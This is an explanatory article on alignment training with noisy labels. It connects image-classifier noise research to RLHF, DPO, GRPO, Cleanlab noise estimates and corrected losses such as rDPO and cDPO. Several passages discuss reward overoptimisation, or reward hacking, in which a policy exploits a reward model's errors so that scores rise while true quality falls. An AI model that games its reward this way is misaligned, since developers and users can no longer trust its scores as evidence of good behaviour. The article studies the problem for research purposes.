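# Applying noisy-label and generalisation methods from deep learning to language-model alignment

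## What do label noise, generalisation and alignment training mean?

Language-model alignment means getting a language model to behave as its developers and users intend. Developers do much of this by training the model on judgements. A person, another model or a program records which of the model's answers are better or correct, and training makes similar answers more likely. Some of these judgements are wrong. Image-recognition researchers met the same problem earlier, because cheap labels from crowd workers and web pages often name the wrong object. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite real-world datasets in which 8.0% to 38.5% of labels are wrong, and review 62 methods for training on such data. Other researchers studied why neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. Alignment researchers now borrow from both bodies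 of work.

### Doing well on unseen data

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset for testing classifiers, holds 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Training runs a neural network on part of the dataset, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. The training error is the share of training examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. The true risk is its chance of getting a newly drawn example wrong. Researchers can't compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training.

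A network generalises when it performs well on unseen data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the mathematical theory of generalisation, which studies the gap between training error and true risk and assumes that old and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. For a network trained on a collection of photographs, a new photograph of a frog from that collection fits the assumption, but a pencil sketch of a frog doesn't.

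Both situations arise in alignment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human judgements to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They tested it on new examples from the same source, using prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They also trained models to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. These models were 72.4% accurate for the labellers whose judgements they were trained on and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. Code and languages other than English differed more from the training data, which was over 96% English and contained very little of either. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, but this was a qualitative test without an error rate, and the theory for same-source examples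 doesn't cover it. Users keep inventing new kinds of request, so alignment depends heavily on this less understood kind of generalisation.

### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. An Inception network (an image classifier, here with about 1.6 million weights) still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

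Standard regularisers made little difference. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Inception could still fit the random labels perfectly, although AlexNet, an older network, could not. With true labels, weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network already generalised without them. Classical theory explains good generalisation by limited capacity, because a model class too restricted to fit arbitrary labels has to pick up real patterns. That explanation does not cover networks that can fit arbitrary labels. Newer accounts attribute their generalisation to a training procedure that favours simple solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual network with low error on new data. Applying a regulariser from image models to language models therefore relies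 more on experiments than on proof.

Networks fit true and wrong labels at different speeds, though, and many noisy-label methods rely on this difference. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for a single pass over the data, from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run, or wrong in nearly every run. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. Real examples share patterns, which makes some of them easy to learn, and networks learn those patterns before they memorise exceptions. Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training, could make noise harder to fit without hurting generalisation on real data.

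Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, give the clearest picture of the sequence. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network. Early on, the network predicted the true class even for many of the photographs whose recorded label was wrong. Later its predictions on those photographs went over to the wrong labels. Ordinary training ended at 81.88% test accuracy. (The 40% is nominal. By the paper's formula a random replacement can land on the true class, so with ten classes only about 36% of the labels would really be wrong. Papers differ on this convention, which makes their noise rates awkward to compare.)

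The gradient, which sets the direction of each weight update, explains why a network learns correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. For every example it contains the factor p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label. At the start, all predictions are about equally uninformed, so all examples affect the weights about equally. Correctly labelled examples of a class move the weights in the same direction, while wrong labels move them in inconsistent directions and partly cancel, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) also notes. Once the network has learned the clean examples, p is close to y for them and they have little effect on the updates. But p − y is large for a photograph with a wrong label if the network predicts the true class, so the wrong labels come to dominate the updates and the network begins to memorise them. Liu and colleagues proved that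 this happens even in a linear model with two clusters of points. Their remedy keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each example and adds a loss term that favours agreement with that average, so that early and mostly correct predictions offset the later effect of the wrong labels. It raised test accuracy to 89.15%.

### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the labels that training is meant to learn. In alignment, the typical example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label has two possible classes, "the first is better" and "the second is better", and the flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded label is the wrong one. Song and colleagues sort noise by what the error rate depends on.

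Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. For example, an annotator who accidentally selects the wrong response in one comparison out of ten, whatever the two responses contain, produces uniform noise with ε = 0.1.

Class-dependent noise has a rate that depends only on the example's true label. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine an annotator who always picks GPT-4's response over GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4's response always comes first, the annotator mislabels every pair whose second response is truly better, and no others. Swapping the two responses in a preference pair and reversing the label leaves the meaning unchanged, a property that labelled photographs lack. Nishimori and colleagues use this property to argue that class-dependent noise is equivalent to uniform noise at the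 average of the two error rates, weighted by how common each class is. For example, if the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel none of those and half of the rest, the equivalent uniform rate is 10%. But even if the order in the GPT-4 example is shuffled, the errors still fall only on pairs where GPT-4 gave the worse response, which the average rate does not show.

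That makes it instance-dependent noise, meaning that the rate of wrong labels varies with the content of the example. A simpler example is an annotator who almost never errs when one response is gibberish, but often errs when two polished responses differ by one wrong date.

How much early learning helps depends on the kind of noise. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, found that networks memorise wrong labels sooner when each class has one particular wrong label than when errors are spread over all classes. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, stopped training early on CIFAR-10 and kept only the images whose recorded label matched the network's prediction. With 50% uniform noise, 94.65% of the kept labels were correct, compared with only 72.53% when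 45% of labels had been moved to one neighbouring class. With 40% instance-dependent noise, 90.77% were correct, but Bai and colleagues generated that noise from image features, and it may not resemble human errors.

A noise rate that an image classifier with many classes can tolerate can make it almost impossible to train a preference model, because preference labels have only two classes. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, the true class still holds 60% of the labels, and each wrong class holds about 4% if the errors are spread evenly. With two classes, every error falls on the only other label, so the split is 60 to 40.

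Remedies for label noise fall into a few families. Loss correction uses known or estimated error rates to adjust the training loss, so that noisy labels lead towards the solution clean labels would give. Noise-tolerant losses don't need these rates; the main type is the symmetric loss, whose values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant. Sample selection identifies examples that are probably mislabelled, often by their high loss early in training, and drops, down-weights or relabels them. Regularisation makes memorisation harder, for instance through early stopping, dropout or label smoothing, which replaces a target of 0 or 1 with a softer one such as 0.1 or 0.9. Ensembling trains several networks and combines their outputs, or uses one network to choose the training examples for another.

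### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Alignment training treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT is its best-known early example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. Supervised training on these answers to about 13,000 prompts produced a starting policy, usually called the reference policy and written π₀ here.

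Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model: a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference in reward:

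P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Writing y⁺ for the response that the labeller chose and y⁻ for the other, training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over the pairs:

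loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Memorisation was already a practical problem at this stage. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its own responses earn high reward. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective has two parts:

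maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange responses that the reward model happens to score highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the solution expresses the reward through the policy:

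r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into the logistic loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

The policy itself now does the reward model's job, and training needs nothing beyond the fixed set of preference pairs.

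For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker gives a response reward 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, every token of response i then receives the same advantage:

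Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others. In the notation of *PrAg-PO* (2026), with the clipping limit renamed c, each token contributes

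min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping ρ removes the incentive to move far in one update. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts with nearly uniform results, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A checker's mistake therefore does not stay with one response. If the checker in the example wrongly rejects one of the two correct responses, the other one's advantage jumps from 1.73 to 2.65.

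Labels can also come from a weaker model. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained on those labels outperforms the weaker model. Researchers measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the weaker model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak labels and 80% when trained on true labels, the PGR is 10/20, or one half.

### Reward modelling is binary classification

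Nishimori and colleagues make the connection to noisy-label theory explicit by treating preference learning as binary classification. The input is the pair of responses, and the label y is +1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is. The classifier's score is the difference in reward, g = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and its prediction is the sign of g. The loss is ℓ(y·g), which equals the reward-model loss when ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). DPO is the same classifier with its reward written in terms of the policy. Any result about binary classification with wrong labels can therefore be restated for preferences, provided its assumptions hold.

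Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for uniform noise. If the true chance of preferring y₁ is σ(g) and labels flip at rate ε, the recorded label favours y₁ with probability

(1 − ε) · σ(g) + ε · σ(−g)

If one response has a 95% probability of being preferred to another, the true reward difference between them is 2.9. When each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.1, the preference probability in the recorded labels falls to 86%, and a model that fits those labels learns a reward difference of 1.8. Label noise with ε below one half preserves the order of the two responses but shrinks the reward difference, and reinforcement learning uses the size of that difference.

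Preference labels can vary even when annotators are careful, unlike the label for a photograph of a frog. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful annotator still picks the lower-reward response some of the time (5% in this example). Training is meant to learn the probabilities of these choices, so only additional label flips are noise. Nobody can tell the two apart from one recorded label per pair.

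The early-learning mechanism also applies to DPO, at least in theory, because the factor p − y appears again in its gradient. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair is weighted by the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the opposite of the recorded label. Once those rewards assign 95% probability to the truly better response, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.95.

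The analogy between a reward model and an image classifier breaks down once the trained models are in use. A classifier's errors do not influence which photographs it receives, so a mistake on one photograph does not affect the others. A reward model's scores are used to train a policy, which is pushed towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand. The fault would hardly show up on a test set of ordinary responses. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response, and a procedure that keeps the top scorer will tend to pick it. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to limit this reward overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as keeping the policy near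 the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The same problem can arise with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. Noisy-label theory mostly bounds the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, but a policy's responses stop coming from that source as it trains.

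## How noisy is alignment data, and why did researchers borrow tools for it?

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real preference dataset, because no complete set of true labels exists to check the dataset's labels against. Researchers have estimated it from disagreement between judges and from models trained on the labels. The estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

### Disagreement between judges

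*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between annotators at about 60 to 70%, compared with the 50% that random guessing would give. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6%.

An agreement rate is not an accuracy. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that two annotators each pick the wrong one with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

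agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16% per annotator, and 63% to about 25%. If Anthropic's researchers never made mistakes, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37%. Annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, agree even when they are wrong, so the formula can underestimate the error rate. It also treats every disagreement as a mistake, although annotators may value different things.

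*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected noise rates from earlier work and concluded that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in alignment are noisy. The rate was 19 to 37% for human annotators on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. Language models acting as judges had rates of 22% on summaries of Reddit posts and roughly 28 to 30% on Anthropic's dialogues. A reward model had a rate of 34.8% on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions. Most of the figures for AI judges and reward models measure disagreement with human labels, so a mistake by either the model or the human counts as noise.

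Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between helpful or harmless replies. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten differences in reward between the chosen and rejected responses for each pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the rejected response had the higher average reward, even though the models had trained on the opposite label. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice.

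To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. They sorted its pairs by average reward difference and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs in the top group, 54.4% where the difference was near zero, and only 16.4% in the bottom group. GPT-4 therefore also rejected most of the labels that the ten reward models disagreed with most strongly. However, GPT-4 and the reward models could share biases, which weakens this result as evidence of human error.

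### What Cleanlab flags

The highest published noise figures come from automatic detection. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Humans, through votes on Reddit comments | 355,456 | 47.77% |
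| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model (GPT-4) | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Cleanlab is based on confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. It uses a model's predictions on examples outside that model's training set, which users usually get by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. For each class, Cleanlab sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class on the examples labelled with it. If the threshold for "bad" is 70%, a response labelled "good" counts as probably bad when the model gives it an 85% chance of being bad. Cleanlab counts such examples to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong, and by default it flags about that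 many of the least plausible ones.

This procedure never compares a label with the truth. If a dataset had two equally common labels that nobody could predict from the text, the model's probabilities would scatter around 50% regardless of the label, and both thresholds would sit near 50%. Cleanlab would then flag nearly half the examples for falling on the wrong side, even if every annotator had chosen sincerely and carefully.

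Pan and colleagues' set-up makes this more likely, because their reward model learns a label for each response on its own, not for a pair. The 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests that they split every pair into one response labelled "chosen" and one labelled "rejected". A good response that lost to a better one would then be labelled "rejected", and nothing in its text would explain why.

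The results that Gao and colleagues collected also include a reward model that disagrees with only 26.3% of SHP's preferences, so SHP can't be as noisy as 47.77% suggests. If 47.77% of those preferences were random flips, no model could match more than 52.23% of them on new pairs, yet this one matches 73.7%. Much of what Cleanlab flagged in SHP must therefore be something other than random error in the comparisons.

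Low estimated noise rates can also be misleading. If an AI judge consistently overrates long answers, its labels are wrong but predictable, so Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them. Pan and colleagues treated the labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as true because their estimated noise rates were low. They then added artificial noise to the training labels and tested how well various methods recovered the originals. This test counts any systematic error in the original labels as correct.

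### How much wrong labels cost

To measure the damage, Gao and colleagues needed a setting in which the true rewards were known. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in dialogue, they trained a large reward model (T5-XXL, with 11 billion weights) on human preferences and treated its scores as the true rewards. They then had a smaller language model, with 770 million weights, write eight responses to each prompt, and grouped the responses at random into four pairs.

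They labelled the pairs with the true rewards and corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise is the uniform noise described earlier.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(reward difference / γ), so most errors fall on close pairs, and a larger γ produces more of them.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

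For each kind, they tuned the settings to reach noise rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the smaller model with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which its response earned a higher true reward than the pre-DPO model's response.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above one half, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The three kinds of noise did about the same damage at equal rates. Strengthening the KL penalty generally didn't help, and increasing dropout made the results significantly worse.

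Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering. They computed the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response in each pair would win, and kept only the pairs where it exceeded a threshold. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 raised the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks, even though it removed more than half the data. These kinds of noise mostly mislabel close pairs, so dropping close pairs lowers the noise rate. Random flips are equally common in close and clear pairs, so filtering did not lower the noise rate or improve the win rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance in every case.

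The filter's probabilities came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Developers don't have such a model, so they would have to get the probabilities from one trained on the noisy labels. The experiment was also an early one that used small models and tested one kind of noise at a time. Still, it showed that training can tolerate moderate noise and that the benefit of filtering depends on which labels are wrong.

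The margin between correct and wrong labels helps to explain why the last few points of noise do so much harm as the flip rate nears 50%. At a flip rate of ε, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2ε of the dataset, which is 60% when ε is 0.2, 20% when it is 0.4 and 10% when it is 0.45. The number of examples needed to detect this margin reliably grows with one over its square. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as much data, 40% requires 25 times as much and 45% requires 100 times as much.

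Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived the same factor for DPO and related losses. They considered two kinds of noise. Mislabelled preferences flip at a fixed rate ε, like the random noise above. Uncertain preferences follow the logistic function of the true reward difference divided by a constant ω, like the stochastic noise. Im and Li analysed a limited number of training steps because developers usually fine-tune language models briefly to avoid overfitting. During these steps the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value, whereas many generalisation theories describe a network whose loss has almost reached its minimum.

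Their model of the data is simple. A language model turns each prompt into a vector of d numbers at its last layer. The prompts form two groups, and the better response is one token for the first group and another token for the second. In each group the vectors cluster around a mean direction, and γ measures how tightly. If the two directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the trained policy's error on new pairs is at most

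c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant. This holds as long as the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

with N the number of training pairs. The flip rate appears only in the condition and not in the bound. Up to some noise level, wrong labels hardly matter, and more data or tighter clusters push that level towards 50%. As ε approaches 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly to one half. The result for uncertain preferences is nearly the same.

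The strength of the bound depends heavily on the clusters. Llama models of the size Im and Li tested have d = 4,096. The exponential factor is then about 10⁻¹⁰ for γ = 0.25, but 0.37 for γ = 0.05, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Im and Li tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that Anthropic had written to probe a model's attitudes. They avoided HH-RLHF because its existing noise, which they put at 25 to 30%, would have hidden the effect of adding small amounts more. Test accuracy held up until the noise rate was fairly high on statements about a willingness to make acausal trades, where the vectors for the two answers were relatively far apart. Accuracy began its linear decline sooner on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the vectors were closer together. Im and Li therefore suggest checking how far apart the vectors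 are in a dataset before choosing a training method, and using a noise-robust one where separation is poor.

The theorem covers single-token responses and defines error in terms of wrongly ranked pairs. Gao and colleagues measured the quality of generated text, which matters more to users, and found a similar pattern, with quality declining slowly at first and then steeply. Neither study covers reinforcement learning in which a policy keeps producing new responses for a reward model to score.

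### Why researchers turned to noisy-label methods

Researchers most often say they borrowed these tools because preference data is visibly flawed. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that such data "is rarely clean" and that good data is often too costly to collect at scale. They attribute the noise to disagreement between annotators, pairs that are hard to tell apart, and labelling errors. They also point out that, unlike the label on a photograph, a preference label can be right about the pair and still push the probability of some tokens in the wrong direction, because a rejected solution may contain correct intermediate steps and a preferred one may contain an invented fact.

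Researchers also borrowed these tools because the two fields share some mathematics. Reward modelling is binary classification, so Nishimori and colleagues could adopt symmetric losses, which other researchers had already proved to be tolerant of label noise. Pan and colleagues argue more loosely that reward modelling is supervised learning from imperfect labels, which makes general noisy-label methods "natural candidates". But they warn that many of these methods assume class-dependent noise, while the noise in preference data is typically instance-dependent.

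Some researchers also see reward overoptimisation, often called reward hacking, as a failure of generalisation. Wang and colleagues observe that a reward model trained on one distribution of responses may perform poorly on others. This can make reinforcement learning unstable and force developers to collect new labels as the policy changes. Pan and colleagues connect the problem to label noise. In their account, the reward model memorises wrong labels, and the policy learns to exploit the resulting errors.

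That account is plausible, but Pan and colleagues' experiments hardly test it. Policies trained with their noise-filtered reward model did refuse more harmful requests. On one set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21.7% to 26.8%. But they ran reinforcement learning for only 20 steps, partly to prevent overoptimisation. The gain shows that a more accurate reward model trains a safer policy, but not whether cleaner labels also prevent reward hacking under long training. They might not, because a reward model can fail on unfamiliar responses even if every training label is correct.

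The most forward-looking reason comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). RLHF works when people can tell good behaviour from bad. The paper considers a model more capable than any human that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so their labels would contain errors however carefully they worked. Hiring more annotators or improving their instructions would not solve this, which makes methods that learn from flawed labels more attractive.

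Burns and colleagues relate their problem to research on noisy labels and cite several of its methods, including noise-robust losses. They describe a weak supervisor's errors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A supervisor who can't follow difficult code will tend to mislabel the difficult examples, and may mislabel them the same way each time. Collecting more labels averages out random flips, but not mistakes the supervisor makes consistently.

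Researchers moved between the fields along with the methods. Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama co-wrote the 2018 paper on co-teaching, a method in which two image classifiers select low-loss training examples for each other. They later worked with Tongliang Liu on instance-dependent noise in image labels. All three co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which treats an automatic checker's mistakes as label noise. For instance, a rule-based checker may reject the correct answer 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Sugiyama also co-wrote the work on symmetric losses by Nishimori and colleagues.

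Older methods have also become standard baselines. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of loss correction that estimates label error rates from a small set of trusted labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as one of 20 baselines for training reward models on noisy feedback, alongside co-teaching and other methods first developed for image classifiers.

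## Can the training loss be changed so that wrong preference labels do less harm?

If labels flip at a known rate, a developer can change the training loss so that the effects of the flips cancel out on average. If the rate is unknown, some losses still have their minimum where it would be with correct labels, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Both ideas come from research on classifiers, and neither requires identifying the wrong labels. The mathematics is settled, but experimental results differ on how much a changed loss helps, and in some experiments plain DPO did better.

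### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss on a pair whose recorded label favours response w over response l. It equals −log σ(h), where h is the implied reward of w minus that of l. If the label is reversed, the loss is L(l, w) = −log σ(−h). Labels flip at rate ε, and the aim is a corrected loss L̂ whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. That gives one equation for pairs in which w is truly better and one for pairs in which l is:

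(1 − ε) · L̂(w, l) + ε · L̂(l, w) = L(w, l)

(1 − ε) · L̂(l, w) + ε · L̂(w, l) = L(l, w)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, leaves

L̂(w, l) = [(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

This algebra is not specific to preferences. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published the general result for binary classifiers in 2013. Chowdhury and two colleagues, including Natarajan, later applied it to DPO and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). The same formula corrects the loss of a separate reward model, and researchers have also adapted it to the rewards that automatic checkers give.

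Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in a 2023 note, has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus sign:

(1 − ε) · L(w, l) + ε · L(l, w)

This is label smoothing, with a target of 1 − ε in place of 1.

An example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that w is certainly better than l. Let p be the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to w being better. Averaging each loss over the noisy labels gives:

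| Loss | Average over noisy labels | Best p | Reward difference at best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.80 log p − 0.20 log(1 − p) | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| cDPO | −0.68 log p − 0.32 log(1 − p) | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | −log p | 1.00 | unlimited |

cDPO puts a weight of 0.8 on w when the label is correct, which happens 80% of the time, and 0.2 when it is wrong, so the average weight on w is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On average, smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips. At a flip rate of 20%, cDPO has the same average target as plain DPO at a flip rate of 32%, and at 40% it has the same average target as plain DPO at 48%.

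All three losses still favour w, so a developer who needs only the order of the responses loses nothing on average by ignoring uniform flips. With ε = 0.2, plain DPO learns about 60% of the true reward difference for a close pair, and the difference it learns never exceeds 1.39, however clear the preference. Since the implied reward contains the factor β, lowering β makes the policy move further for the same reward difference, which offsets part of the shrinkage. Ordinary tuning of β may therefore achieve some of what a correction does.

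A less familiar option is to account for the flips when predicting the recorded label. If the policy gives w a probability p of being better, the recorded label favours w with probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is −log q. Classification researchers call this forward correction. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on this loss, and object to both losses because their averages over the flips differ from the clean loss. The objection has less force against forward correction, because the average of −log q is lowest when q matches the true frequency of recorded labels, which happens exactly when p is the true preference probability. In the example, forward correction's target is also 1.00. Chowdhury and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

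### What the correction costs

These averages describe a model that has to give one answer to many similar pairs whose labels flip independently. A real dataset usually has one label per pair, and a large network can fit individual pairs, so the behaviour of each loss on a single pair matters too. Because −log σ(−h) = −log σ(h) + h, both modified losses reduce to the DPO loss plus or minus a multiple of h:

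cDPO = L(w, l) + ε · h

rDPO = L(w, l) − ε / (1 − 2ε) · h

On a single pair, the cDPO loss is lowest at a finite reward difference h, where p reaches 1 − ε. Under rDPO, the first term approaches zero as h grows while the second keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. Training can always reduce the rDPO loss by widening the gap between two responses the policy already separates.

The same point follows from the gradient. Each loss raises the probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the recorded loser, with a weight that depends on p, which is now the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. The table includes the sigmoid loss and ROPO, which come up below.

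| Loss | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 − p − ε | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Forward correction, ε = 0.2 | (1 − 2ε) · p(1 − p)/q | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROPO, α = 2 and γ = 0.1 | (αp + γ)(1 − p) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

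Once the policy gives the truly better response a probability of 0.95, plain DPO gives each flipped pair a weight of 0.95 and each correct pair a weight of only 0.05. If 20% of pairs are flipped, the net weight towards the better response is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.15, so training lowers that response's probability. rDPO changes the weights to 1.28 for flipped pairs and 0.38 for correct ones. The net weight is then 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.05, the same as DPO would give on clean labels.

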